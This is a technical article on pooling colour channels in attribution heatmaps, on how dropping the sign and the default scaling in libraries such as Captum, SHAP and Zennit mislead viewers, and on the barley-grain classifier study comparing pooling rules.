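Readers can tell that a positive-only map leaves out negative values if its colours match. Seldon's documentation for Alibi lists shades of green as the default for positive values alone and shades of red for negative values alone, so nobody would expect an all-green scale to show negative values. Anyone who wants both the positive and negative maps has to sum the channels and remove the unwanted sign in the same order for each. Over the four example pixels, summing first gives a positive total of 9 and a negative total of −15, while removing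 the unwanted sign first gives 17 and −23. Both pairs add up to −6, the true change in the output. Adding 17 to −15 gives 2, which has the wrong sign.

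## Max-absolute and L2 pooling: only the size is kept

Max-absolute and L2 pooling discard the sign of every channel score before combining the scores, so neither rule can return a negative value. Max-absolute pooling keeps the largest size at each pixel:

$$M^{\text{maxabs}} = \max_c |R_c|$$

L2 pooling squares the scores, adds them and takes the square root. Some researchers divide by the number of channels before taking the root, which gives the root-mean-square (RMS):

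$$M^{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C} R_c^2} \qquad\qquad M^{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} R_c^2}$$

Tětková and colleagues use the RMS, which is the L2 value divided by $\sqrt{C}$, so the two are as interchangeable as the sum and the mean. Two similar methods are the sum of absolute values $\sum_c |R_c|$, usually called L1 pooling, and squared L2 pooling, which omits the root.

| Pixel | Max-absolute | RMS | L2 | L1 | Squared L2 |
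|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5.20 | 9 | 27 |
| B | 6 | 4.90 | 8.49 | 12 | 72 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5.20 | 9 | 27 |
| D | 8 | 4.69 | 8.12 | 10 | 66 |

Pixels A and C are now identical in every column, although their raw scores are exact opposites. B, which mean pooling left blank, is among the strongest pixels under all these rules.

Max-absolute pooling ranks D first because D has the largest single score. The other rules count both of B's scores of size 6 and rank B slightly ahead of D.

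The RMS also has a simple relation to the mean:

$$(M^{\text{rms}})^2 = (M^{\text{mean}})^2 + \text{variance of the channel scores}$$

A's RMS comes entirely from its mean, because its channels are equal. B's mean is zero, so its RMS comes entirely from the difference between red and green. For D, the squared mean is 4 and the variance is 18. An L2 map combines the two, so a viewer can't tell which made a pixel bright.

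### How far apart the two rules can be

Let $m$ be the largest absolute score at a pixel. No squared score is larger than $m^2$, so the average of the squares isn't either, and the RMS is at most $m$. One of the squares equals $m^2$ and the others are at least zero, so their average is at least $m^2/C$. Taking roots gives

$$M^{\text{rms}} \;\le\; M^{\text{maxabs}} \;\le\; \sqrt{C}\, M^{\text{rms}}$$

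The two rules give the same value when all channels have scores of the same size, as in A and C. They differ most when only one channel has a nonzero score. D is close to that case, with a ratio of 8 to 4.69, or 1.71.

With three channels, a pixel's max-absolute value is at most $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) times its RMS. If one pixel's max-absolute value is more than 1.73 times another's, the RMS ranks them in the same order. Pixels with closer values can swap places, but only if their scores are spread differently over the channels. Attribution scores often differ between pixels by much more than this factor, so the two maps usually look alike. Consistent with this, Tětková and colleagues got nearly the same scores from both rules in most of their tests. For LIME, which copies one number to every channel, the two rules give the same value.

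A factor of 1.73 can still be visible. If the software divides each map by its highest value, A and C appear at 38% of full strength under max-absolute pooling and 61% under L2. The bound also rises with the number of channels, reaching 3.6 for 13 channels.

### What each rule measures on a gradient map

For gradient maps, every pooling rule answers a question about how the output would respond to a small change at the pixel. Write $g_c$ for the derivative in channel $c$ and $\delta_c$ for the change made to that channel. To first order, the output changes by

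$$\Delta f \approx \sum_c g_c\,\delta_c$$

Nothing limits this sum until someone sets a budget for the change. Each pooling rule is the largest rise available under a particular budget:

| Change allowed at the pixel | Pooling rule | Rise at B | Rise at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes adding up to 1 | Max-absolute | 6 | 8 |
| A step of length 1 in colour space | L2 | 8.49 | 8.12 |
| Up to 1 in each channel, up or down | L1 | 12 | 10 |
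| One unit of intensity added, in any mix of channels | Signed max | 6 | 1 |
| One third added to every channel | Mean | 0 | −2 |

If the absolute changes can add up to at most 1, it is best to change only the channel with the largest absolute derivative, which at D means lowering green by 1. The same amount of change in another channel would have less effect. *Part 4 general steepest descent*, a set of interactive teaching notes, shows that the best step in a general optimisation problem also runs along a single axis under this kind of limit.

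If the step's length is limited to 1, the best step follows the gradient, and the rise equals the gradient's length. At D, this step lowers green by 0.98 and raises red and blue by 0.12 each. If each channel has its own limit of 1, the best step moves every channel by 1 in whichever direction helps, and the rise equals the sum of the absolute derivatives.

The signed maximum applies when the budget allows only additions to the channels. The rise in the output is then a weighted average of the derivatives, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With mean pooling, all the channels move together, so there is no choice in how to divide the budget, and at D the output falls.

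The first three rules in the table are the dual norms of their budgets. *Optimization for Data Science*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, gives the general relation, in which a budget measured in the $L_p$ norm leads to the $L_q$ norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Setting $p$ to 1, 2 and infinity gives max-absolute, L2 and L1.

Research on adversarial examples, images altered very slightly to fool a classifier, relies on the same result. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) applies it to a whole image and to the training loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is. To first order, the worst small change raises the loss by the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. In the paper's experiments, this first-order term dominated for changes too small for people to notice. The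 estimate fails, as the gradient itself does, where the network's response has flattened out.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compare the worst change with a random one. An attacker picks the direction in each channel so that the effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise partly cancel. L2 pooling measures sensitivity to this random noise. If the red, green and blue values each receive independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in the output has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ times the L2 value. At pixel D, noise with standard deviation 0.1 changes the output with standard deviation 0.81. An attacker allowed to move each channel by up to 0.1 could raise the output by 1.0.

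### Choosing a budget

Simonyan and colleagues designed their maps to show which pixels need the smallest change. For a colour image, the answer depends on how the change is measured. To raise the output by 1, D needs a total absolute change of 1/8 and B needs 1/6, so D needs the smaller change. Measured by length in colour space, the change is 0.123 for D and 0.118 for B, so B needs the smaller one. The max-absolute rule that Simonyan and colleagues chose is the right one for total absolute change, or for changing only one channel.

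Their own use of the maps needed little more than a rough ranking of the pixels. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile as samples of the object and those below the 30th as samples of the background, then used a colour segmentation program to find the object's outline. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on image labels, not on object locations, so the sizes of the derivatives evidently carry a good deal of information about location, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

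Unlike the other two size rules, L2 doesn't depend on the choice of colour axes. Suppose a program describes each pixel using three new perpendicular axes of unit length, one of which runs from green towards red. B's gradient of 6, −6 and 0 points along that axis, so its new components are 8.49, 0 and 0. The L2 value is still 8.49, while max-absolute rises from 6 to 8.49 and L1 falls from 12 to 8.49. L2 is therefore probably the better choice for someone who thinks of a pixel as having a colour rather than three unrelated numbers.

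All of these interpretations assume that a unit change means the same thing in every channel. This is reasonable for red, green and blue on a common scale, but much less so for hue, lightness and saturation. Rescaling one channel changes its derivative and therefore its weight in the pooled score.

The budgets don't apply to contribution maps, because a contribution already includes the distance between the input and the baseline. There is a rough equivalent if the contributions are exact and additive. The max-absolute value is then the largest change that resetting one channel to the baseline could cause. If a separate coin toss decides whether to reset each channel, the standard deviation of the output is half the L2 value. Both quantities measure how much the output could change, not the pixel's overall effect on it.

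### Noise that doesn't average out

Raw gradient maps usually look grainy because scores jump from pixel to pixel, even in plain background. Dropping the sign changes how this grain appears. Suppose, as in the discussion of max pooling, that an irrelevant pixel's three scores are independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean-pooled score then averages 0, the signed maximum averages 0.85, and the RMS averages $\sqrt{8/(3\pi)}$, about 0.92.

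For max-absolute pooling, the chance that one absolute score stays below $t$ is $2\Phi(t) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. All three stay below $t$ with the cube of that probability, so the average is

$$\int_0^\infty \left[1 - (2\Phi(t) - 1)^3\right] dt = \frac{12}{\pi^{3/2}}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.33$$

Comparing the raw averages isn't quite fair, because the rules also give different values to relevant pixels. The next table therefore compares each rule's average on pure noise with its averages for two relevant pixels that have the same noise added to their true scores. One has a true score of 5 in every channel, and the other has 5 in one channel and 0 in the rest.

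| Pooling rule | Average on pure noise | As a share of a 5, 5, 5 pixel | As a share of a 5, 0, 0 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value of the mean | 0.46 | 9% | 28% |
| Mean of absolute values (L1/3) | 0.80 | 16% | 36% |
| Signed max | 0.85 | 14% | 17% |
| RMS | 0.92 | 18% | 31% |
| Max-absolute | 1.33 | 23% | 27% |
| Mean of squares (squared L2/3) | 1.00 | 4% | 11% |

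On a scale from white at zero to dark at the maximum, the irrelevant parts of a max-absolute map would be about a quarter as strong as a relevant pixel and would look like a thin haze over the whole picture. A mean-pooled map isn't blank there either, since single pixels scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.58. But neighboring positive and negative pixels cancel when the eye, or a program that shrinks the image, blends them. Over a patch of 100 such pixels, the mean-pooled scores typically average within 0.06 of zero, while the average RMS stays close to 0.92.

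The haze makes it easy to believe that the model relies slightly on every pixel. The mean avoids that impression by producing less haze, but it also hides pixels like B, so it isn't necessarily the better rule. Max-absolute pooling does worse than RMS when the real signal is spread over all three channels and slightly better when it is in only one. Squaring suppresses the haze without changing the order of the pixels, but it also makes moderately relevant pixels fainter. It can raise or lower benchmark scores that add up the values inside a region.

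Real noise is rarely independent between channels. If all three channels carried identical noise, every rule that drops the sign would average 0.80 before squaring, so max-absolute, RMS and L1/3 would give the same result, but the haze would remain.

A better remedy is to reduce the noise while the scores still have signs. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the scores from noisy copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution formulas, points out that averaging absolute values isn't the same as taking the absolute value of the average. The version of SmoothGrad that takes absolute values before averaging is therefore no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

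Whether the software averages before or after taking absolute values can make a large difference. If the noise is independent between 50 copies, averaging the signed gradients reduces its standard deviation from 1 to 0.14, and max-absolute pooling then gives a haze of 0.19 instead of 1.33. If the software takes absolute values first, each channel settles near 0.80 no matter how many copies it averages. Averaging then removes the graininess but leaves a smooth haze, which is arguably more misleading because it no longer looks like noise.

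Arras and colleagues also tried SmoothGrad with squared derivatives, which has the same property. Squaring can therefore happen in the attribution method or in the pooling. Summing squared derivatives over the channels gives exactly the same map as applying squared L2 pooling to the ordinary gradient, so readers need a description of both steps to know what was computed.

### Studies that add up absolute scores

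L1 pooling isn't one of the four rules that Tětková's group compared, but it is common in recent work, usually when the question is about the location or amount of attribution rather than its direction.

Katakam asked whether gradient statistics from the training set could help a map locate the relevant pixels. The method multiplies each absolute derivative by a weight before summing over the channels. The weight is larger for input values whose derivatives were large across the training images. The main measure was the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the correct region, where 1 is a perfect match. The weighting raised it from 0.201 to 0.314 on small greyscale images with a signal in a fixed place.

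Those images have only one channel, so pooling did not contribute to that gain. On colour pictures of geometric objects, the overlap was 0.124 without the weights and 0.129 with them. Katakam presents 0.129 as an 18% improvement on Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.109, but a random map scored 0.130. The colour results are therefore weak evidence for the weighting, and they provide little evidence for or against L1 pooling.

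Katakam also states that absolute and squared derivatives rank the pixels in the same order. This is always true for greyscale images, but not always for colour ones. Adding absolute values ranks a pixel with derivatives of 4, 4 and 4 above D (12 to 10), while adding squares ranks it below D (48 to 66).

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether attribution maps show what a model has learned or just what stands out in the picture. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs and put a pale watermark on some photographs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. They averaged the absolute scores over the colour channels, then compared the average inside the watermarked area with the average over the whole image.

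The watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, regardless of the model's training data. Depending on the attribution method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Models trained on data where the watermark indicated dogs did rely on it, since their performance fell sharply on images where that link was removed.

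How far this result generalizes depends on the choice of pooling. Clark and colleagues deliberately took absolute values to measure importance without tying it to one class. But a useful watermark should push the output towards "dog", while an uninformative one might push some channels up and others down with little net effect. Absolute scores can be equally large in both cases. The study gives good reason to distrust unsigned heatmaps for finding such clues, but leaves open whether a signed sum would have separated the two kinds of model better.

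In another experiment, they reversed the encoding so that high numbers stood for dark colours, which left the pictures unchanged. For two methods, Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, the watermarked area then received less importance than the same area without a watermark. This is probably because these methods scale a score by the input's distance from a baseline of zero. Zero now meant white, so the pale watermark was close to zero. Taking absolute values can't remove this dependence, because the encoding changes the size of the scores as well as their sign.

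*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies the rule further inside the network. The paper examines which parts of a training image influenced the prediction for a test image. One experiment takes gradients with respect to the activations in an intermediate layer, averages their absolute values over the channels and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The maps marked the same object from layer to layer, but at the last convolutional layer the highlighted area spread well beyond it. An intermediate layer often has hundreds of channels, each representing a learned pattern instead of a colour, so a signed average over them would have no simple meaning like "brighter".

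## What a viewer cannot see once the sign is gone

The four pooling rules turn the same four example pixels into different heatmaps. The table gives each pixel's colour on the scale that Tětková and colleagues use, where red is negative and green is positive. The percentages compare each pixel with the largest absolute value on the same map. The second column assumes the scores are contributions.

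| Pixel | Effect on the output | Mean | Max | Max-absolute | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raised it by 9 | Green, 100% | Green, 50% | Green, 38% | Green, 61% |
| B | No net effect | White | Green, 100% | Green, 75% | Green, 100% |
| C | Lowered it by 9 | Red, 100% | Red, 50% | Green, 38% | Green, 61% |
| D | Lowered it by 6 | Red, 67% | Green, 17% | Green, 100% | Green, 96% |

The mean map shows one pixel in favour of the class, two against it and one that seems to play no part. This is correct for the net effects but hides the contrast between red and green in B. The max map shows three pixels in favour, including D, which lowered the output. The max-absolute and L2 maps are entirely green. A viewer who learned from the mean map that green means support would conclude that every pixel supported the class, but together the pixels lowered the output by 6.

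Drawing the last two maps in shades of a single colour avoids the false green, but A and C still have the same shade. Any pixel on such a map could have raised or lowered the output, so the same map is consistent with 16 combinations of support and opposition. If a two-class model scores "cat" as $f$ and "dog" as $-f$, both classes have the same max-absolute map and the same L2 map.

Grad-CAM drops negative values too, but the result is less confusing. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the usual justification that the user only wants to see the parts of the image that contribute to the chosen class. Grad-CAM leaves areas that count against the class blank, so the viewer misses them, whereas a magnitude map shows them and the viewer will probably mistake them for evidence for the class.

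### Contributions lose more than gradients

The sign of a contribution shows whether it is evidence for or against a class. When Samek and colleagues explained the score for "9" on a handwritten 3, one gap in the digit counted for a 9 and another against it. An unsigned map would highlight both gaps in the same colour.

*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* quotes a similar example from SHAP's documentation. The figure shows ten heatmaps for each handwritten digit, one for each possible answer. Red pixels raise the score for that answer and blue pixels lower it. The blank middle of a zero is important. Without the two colours, a viewer might see that the middle affected several of the ten scores but not which ones it raised.

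A gradient's sign carries less information of this kind, because it only gives the direction of a useful change. Viewers need the sign if they want to change the prediction by editing the image, but not if they only want to know where the model is sensitive.

The sign of a gradient is easy to mistake for the sign of a contribution. *Saliency Maps* suggests highlighting "negative and positive contributions separately" when drawing a gradient map, although the values in a plain gradient map aren't contributions. A reader who sees red and green areas on a gradient map could make the same mistake, especially if the colour bar is labelled only "negative" and "positive".

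### The case for absolute gradients

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov et al., 2017) makes the best-known argument for dropping the sign. It found that absolute gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and suggested that this was because the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a light ball on a dark background positive ones, even though the classifier should recognise both as balls.

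For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they favoured keeping the sign. The digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient means that brightening that pixel, and so adding to the digit's stroke, would raise the class score.

A toy detector shows what happens with the two balls. Let $b$ be the brightness of the ball and $g$ the brightness of the ground behind it, and let the model respond to contrast in either direction:

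$$f = (b - g)^2$$

The gradient is $2(b-g)$ for the ball and the negative of that for the ground.

| | Dark ball ($b$ = 0.1, $g$ = 0.9) | Light ball ($b$ = 0.9, $g$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gradient, ball and ground | −1.6 and 1.6 | 1.6 and −1.6 |
| Absolute gradient, ball and ground | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1.6 and 1.6 |
| Integrated Gradients from black, ball and ground | −0.08 and 0.72 | 0.72 and −0.08 |
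| Integrated Gradients from white, ball and ground | 0.72 and −0.08 | −0.08 and 0.72 |

The output is the same for both pictures, but every gradient changes sign. Averaging signed gradient maps over many photographs of balls would cancel them out. Absolute gradients give both pictures the same map, which is what Smilkov and colleagues wanted.

The argument is weaker for a single picture, because the viewer can look at the photograph as well as the heatmap. A negative gradient on a dark ball means that making the ball darker would raise the score, so its darkness helps the score, while a positive gradient means that making it lighter would raise the score. An absolute map shows these two different findings about the model in the same way. The dependence on context is a reason to read a signed gradient map alongside the image, and only a weak reason to discard the sign.

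Calling a map "clearer" is also a judgement by eye. Part of the improvement may come from texture, because gradients of opposite sign on a textured object blend into a pale patch, while their absolute values add up to a solid shape. A solid shape isn't necessarily a better explanation. Kavak and Wachinger warn that an unsigned edge detector can locate objects well without reflecting the model's decision, and in their own tests neither signed nor absolute gradients scored better on every measure.

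The ball example does not justify taking absolute values of contributions. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value zero, multiplying the gradient by the input gives a black ball a score of zero, so the ball can never appear on the map. The toy detector's dark ball isn't quite black and scores −0.08 with a black baseline, against 0.72 for the ground. Taking the absolute value leaves the ball almost invisible at 0.08, while changing the baseline to white raises its score to 0.72.

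Kavak and Wachinger found the same problem in real images. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline largely failed to mark dark objects such as a ski mask. To address this, they averaged over baselines of random noise, so that dark pixels no longer matched the baseline.

Smilkov's group used a two-colour scale to compare classes in photographs. For pictures containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they scaled each class's gradient map to between 0 and 1 and subtracted one map from the other. Red and blue showed which class score was more sensitive to each pixel. The sign of this difference does not show whether a pixel supported either class.

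### When negative means the other class

In a classifier with a thousand classes, a negative score shows that a pixel counted against one class, but not which other class it favoured. With only two classes, a pixel that counts against one counts for the other. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (Garret, Vacavant and Frindel, 2025) studies networks that label every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) of a medical scan as blood vessel or background. The network's output at each voxel is high for vessel and low for background, so a positive attribution points towards vessel and a negative one towards background.

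The scans that Garret and colleagues used have one value per voxel, so there are no channels to pool, and only taking the absolute value could remove the sign. That would make evidence for a vessel look the same as evidence against one. They kept the sign and looked for compact blobs of positive attribution around points that the network had correctly labelled as vessel. They found these blobs near the point in 99.7% of the maps for a dataset used mostly for liver vessels, and in 94.6% of the maps for a dataset of brain vessels. The typical blob was centred less than one voxel from the point.

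These are gradient maps, so a positive value means that brightening the voxel would push the output towards "vessel", but Garret and colleagues describe the value as the voxel's own influence on the prediction. Vessels usually look brighter than their surroundings in these types of scan, so the two readings probably agree most of the time, much as they do for white digits on black.

The study's main measure of concentration drops the sign because it averages absolute attributions. The average inside the blobs was about 109 times the average outside for the first dataset and 356 times for the second, which is good evidence that the networks relied on a very small neighbourhood. These ratios don't show whether the weak attribution outside the blobs favoured vessel or background, which would matter to a doctor asking why the network missed part of a vessel.

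Garret and colleagues also mention a disease classifier trained with a penalty meant to make attribution negative in healthy areas. A viewer could not tell from a max-absolute or L2 map whether the penalty had worked.

### Keeping zero at the neutral colour

A signed map needs a diverging colour scale, which has a neutral colour in the middle and a different colour on each side, such as blue, white and red. The neutral colour should stand for zero, because viewers will read one side's colour as positive and the other's as negative. An unsigned map needs a sequential scale, which gets steadily stronger from one end to the other, such as from white to red.

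Min–max scaling breaks this link. If $m$ is the lowest score on the map and $M$ the highest, it places a score $s$ at

$$t = \frac{s - m}{M - m}$$

where 0 is one end of the colour scale and 1 the other. White is at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which corresponds to a score of $(m+M)/2$. That is zero only if the lowest and highest scores are equally far from zero.

Zennit's documentation demonstrates the effect on a ripple pattern with scores from −0.5 to 1. White stands for the midpoint, 0.25, and zero is light blue, a third of the way along the scale. Positive scores below 0.25 are also blue, so the pattern looks mostly negative. If a map's scores ran from 2 to 10, all those below 6 would be blue even though none was negative.

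A pixel's colour also depends on the scores of the other pixels in the picture. The mean-pooled scores in the example run from −3 to 3, so B, at zero, is white. If someone crops out pixel C, the scores run from −2 to 3, white moves to 0.5, and B turns pale blue even though its score is still zero.

Min–max scaling can make an unsigned map look signed. The max-absolute values of example pixels A, B, C and D are 3, 6, 3 and 8. After scaling, a blue-white-red colormap shows A and C as full blue and D as full red. A viewer would conclude that A opposed the class and D strongly supported it, when in fact A supported it and D opposed it.

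Zennit's plotting function uses min–max scaling and the blue-white-red scale by default. The documentation recommends the symmetric setting for signed scores, which keeps zero white. For absolute scores, it suggests fixing the bottom of the scale at zero, since the lowest score may be above zero. Its first code example sums absolute values and starts the scale at zero but doesn't specify a colour scale, so with the default one, zero would be blue and half the maximum would be white.

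DIANNA, another open-source explanation library, also uses a blue-white-red colour map by default and stretches it over the heatmap's full range. It overlays the heatmap on the original photograph with both half transparent, so the photograph's blues and reds can mix with the heatmap's. A blue sky might then look like negative evidence. Captum avoids this by turning the photograph grey before adding the heatmap.

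### How strong the strongest colour should be

Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves zero at zero, but the choice of number still affects what a viewer concludes. Tětková and colleagues compare four choices for one mean-pooled map: its own maximum, the maximum over a set of maps from the same method, its own 99th percentile, and the 99th percentile over the set.

An invented example with two images shows how much they can differ. In both images, a tenth of the pixels are relevant and the rest score zero, except for one stray pixel in the first image that scores 100. The relevant pixels score 10 in the first image and 2 in the second. The table shows how strong the relevant pixels look.

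| Scores divided by | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of each image | 10% | 100% |
| Maximum over both images | 10% | 2% |
| 99th percentile of each image | 100% | 100% |
| 99th percentile over both images | 100% | 20% |

With separate maxima, the image with the weaker evidence looks ten times stronger. Separate percentiles remove the effect of the stray pixel but make the two images look equal. Both shared scales show that the first image has five times as much attribution per relevant pixel, but with the shared maximum the stray pixel makes the relevant pixels in both images very faint. Tětková and colleagues recommend the shared percentile, which keeps these pixels visible, although an image with uniformly weak scores may look almost blank. On signed maps, the maximum or percentile should come from the absolute scores. Otherwise a map with scores between −10 and 1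 would have a limit of 1, and most of its negative range would lie outside the scale.

Extreme scores are common enough that most tools cap them. Smilkov et al. found that gradient maps could come out almost entirely black without a cap at about the 99th percentile.

Captum instead adds up the absolute pooled scores from smallest to largest and sets the limit at the score where the running total reaches 98% of the sum. This may not cap a very large outlier. Suppose one pixel in a 10,000-pixel picture scores 10,000 and the others score 1. The outlier accounts for about half the total, so Captum sets the limit at 10,000 and the other pixels become invisible. With the limit at the 99th percentile, which is 1, the other pixels would all appear at full strength.

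### What plotting software does by default

Whether a map keeps its signs often depends on software settings that users may never look at. By default, Captum's plotting function sums the signed channel scores and then takes the absolute value of the sum. But Captum's gradient method, Saliency, takes the absolute value of each channel before the plotting function receives the scores, according to its class documentation.

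A figure comparing gradients with Integrated Gradients can therefore use two pooling rules even when the user makes the same plotting call for both. If both methods computed pixel B's scores as 6, −6 and 0, the gradient map would show 12 and the Integrated Gradients map 0. If the user only sets the plotting function to show both signs, the gradient map will be entirely green beside a red and green Integrated Gradients map, and a reader might conclude that there were no negative gradients. The user also has to switch off the absolute value in the gradient method.

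Captum also has modes that use the attribution as a mask, keeping high-scoring parts of the photograph visible and fading out the rest. These modes can't display both signs, because a pixel can't be less than fully transparent, and the code stops with an error if the user requests both. With the default absolute values, the parts that counted against the class stay visible too. Choosing positive values only would be safer if the visible area is meant to show the evidence for the prediction.

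SHAP's image plot keeps the sign. The SHAP documentation doesn't explain how the plot removes the channel dimension, but a copy of the plotting code on the website of Snyk, a software security company, computes a signed sum over the channels. The colour limits are equally far from zero, at plus and minus the 99.9th percentile of the absolute sums over all the images and classes in the figure. The ten maps for a handwritten digit therefore share one scale, so a viewer can compare them. Newer versions of SHAP may differ from this copy.

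In the *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a Google research group, users choose between two functions. One combines the absolute values of the channels into a greyscale picture from 0 to 1. The other combines the signed values into a range from −1 to 1 and leaves zero unchanged. PAIR recommends the first if the sign is unimportant and refers readers to the SmoothGrad paper for advice.

The library's main example draws a smoothed Integrated Gradients map with the greyscale function, which drops the sign. Smilkov's group argued for dropping the sign of gradients, but their argument about dark and light balls doesn't apply to the contributions that Integrated Gradients computes. The smoothing function's "magnitude" option is on by default and the instructions don't explain it, so anyone who wants a signed map should check that the smoothed scores still include negative values before drawing them.

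The next table shows what each tool would give pixels B and D before scaling, assuming that "combines" means adding up in PAIR's case.

| Tool | Rule for the channels | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, plotting function | Signed sum, then absolute value | 0 | 6 |
| Captum, Saliency followed by plotting | Absolute values, then sum | 12 | 10 |
| SHAP, image plot | Signed sum | 0 | −6 |
| PAIR, greyscale function | Absolute values, then sum | 12 | 10 |
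| PAIR, diverging function | Signed sum | 0 | −6 |
| Xplique, Saliency | Largest absolute value | 6 | 8 |
| Zennit | The user's choice | – | – |

Only SHAP's plot and PAIR's diverging function would show that D counted against the class. None of the tools that keep the sign would show that B had any scores.

### What a caption should report

A reader can't work out the pooling rule from a finished heatmap, so the caption has to supply it. Kavak and Wachinger's captions are a good model because they give the formula for the pooled score, the meaning of each colour, the colour of zero and the percentile at which the scale stops. They also state that the images are a random sample, so readers needn't suspect that someone picked the most flattering ones.

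A formula in the caption is better than a name, since "sum of attributions" and "max pooling" can each refer to more than one rule. For contributions, the caption should also name the class and the baseline, because the meaning of a negative score depends on both. If a figure has several heatmaps, readers need to know whether they share a colour scale.

All this fits in a caption of a few lines. For a signed map, it might read: "Integrated Gradients for 'dog', black baseline, summed over the red, green and blue channels with signs kept. Pixels shown in green raised the class score, pixels shown in red lowered it, and white marks a sum of zero. All six images share one scale, capped at the 99th percentile of the absolute sums." For an unsigned gradient map, it might read: "Largest absolute gradient of the 'dog' score over the three colour channels. The darker the pixel, the more a small change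 in one of its channels would affect the score, in either direction."

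## Four pooling rules compared on images of barley grains

Tětková and colleagues computed attribution maps for two image classifiers, pooled each map in four ways and ran the pooled maps through the same tests. For one classifier's gradient maps, mean pooling was best at picking out the pixels the network needed and worst at matching an annotator's marks.

### Two classifiers and thirteen attribution methods

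The images come from EyeFoss, an instrument for grading grain. Its camera records seven channels, including ultraviolet, near-infrared and a height map, but the study used only red, green and blue. Each image shows one barley grain with the background masked.

One classifier detects pink fusarium, a fungal infection that can leave pink areas on the grain. The other detects skinned grains, which have lost a third or more of their husk or have an exposed or damaged germ. Tětková and colleagues chose defects visible in the grain's colour and structure because a network might recognise a type of grain from the outline of the mask alone. They trained the same small convolutional architecture separately for each defect.

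| | Pink fusarium | Skinned |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 18,828 | 10,308 |
| Accuracy on test images | 96.23% | 95.78% |
| Images sampled for testing explanations | 400 | 400 |
| Sampled images classified correctly | 389 | 383 |
| Images with an annotator's marks | 173 | 145 |

Half the sampled images show the defect and half don't.

The thirteen attribution methods include gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and three variants of LRP. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those at a baseline. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change how gradients pass backwards through the ReLUs, and Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Occlusion covers a small patch of the image and records how the output changes.

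### How the tests score a map

The study's version of pixel-flipping stops after the highest-scoring 20% of the pixels. Let $p(t)$ be the probability of the correct class after a share $t$ of all the pixels has gone. The score is

$$\frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2}\left(1 - \frac{p(t)}{p(0)}\right)dt$$

A score of 0 means the probability never moved, and 1 means it collapsed at once. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, used the same formula but painted the pixels black, whereas the barley study sets them to the mean value of the image. Before sorting the pixels, the barley study adds tiny random numbers to their attribution values to break ties. LIME and SHAP give all pixels in a segment the same value, so those pixels are replaced in random order.

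Iterative Removal of Features (IROF) removes whole segments instead of single pixels. Rieger and Hansen (2020) designed it in *IROF* because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so losing one may not affect the output. The test averages the scores in each segment, replaces segments from the highest average to the lowest until none are left, and measures the area over the probability curve. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a map that finds a few very sensitive pixels can do well at pixel-flipping and badly at IROF, while a map that finds the right regions can do the opposite.

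The original IROF formula averages absolute scores, so a LIME map and its unsigned version would get the same result. The barley study describes a plain average, and removing the sign changes its LIME results, so its version of IROF evidently uses the sign.

The replacement colour can matter as much as the test. Rieger and Hansen used forty ImageNet photographs to check whether each test distinguished a gradient map from random removal. IROF distinguished them clearly when the replacement was the mean colour (p = 0.0000036) but not when it was black (p = 0.12).

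The other two tests compare a map with the annotator's marks. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gets 1. When an annotation marks areas both for and against the defect, the study averages the ROC-AUC over each pair of positive, neutral and negative areas. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total positive score that falls inside the marks. The study reports it only for max-absolute and L2 pooling, on the grounds that it needs non-negative scores.

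### The reversal on pink fusarium

These are Tětková and colleagues' results for plain gradients. Higher is better throughout.

| Classifier and test | Mean | Max | Max-absolute | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink fusarium, pixel-flipping | 0.697 | 0.390 | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| Pink fusarium, IROF | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.218 | 0.219 |
| Pink fusarium, ROC-AUC | 0.731 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Skinned, pixel-flipping | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.538 | 0.548 |
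| Skinned, IROF | 0.365 | 0.322 | 0.314 | 0.313 |
| Skinned, ROC-AUC | 0.707 | 0.838 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

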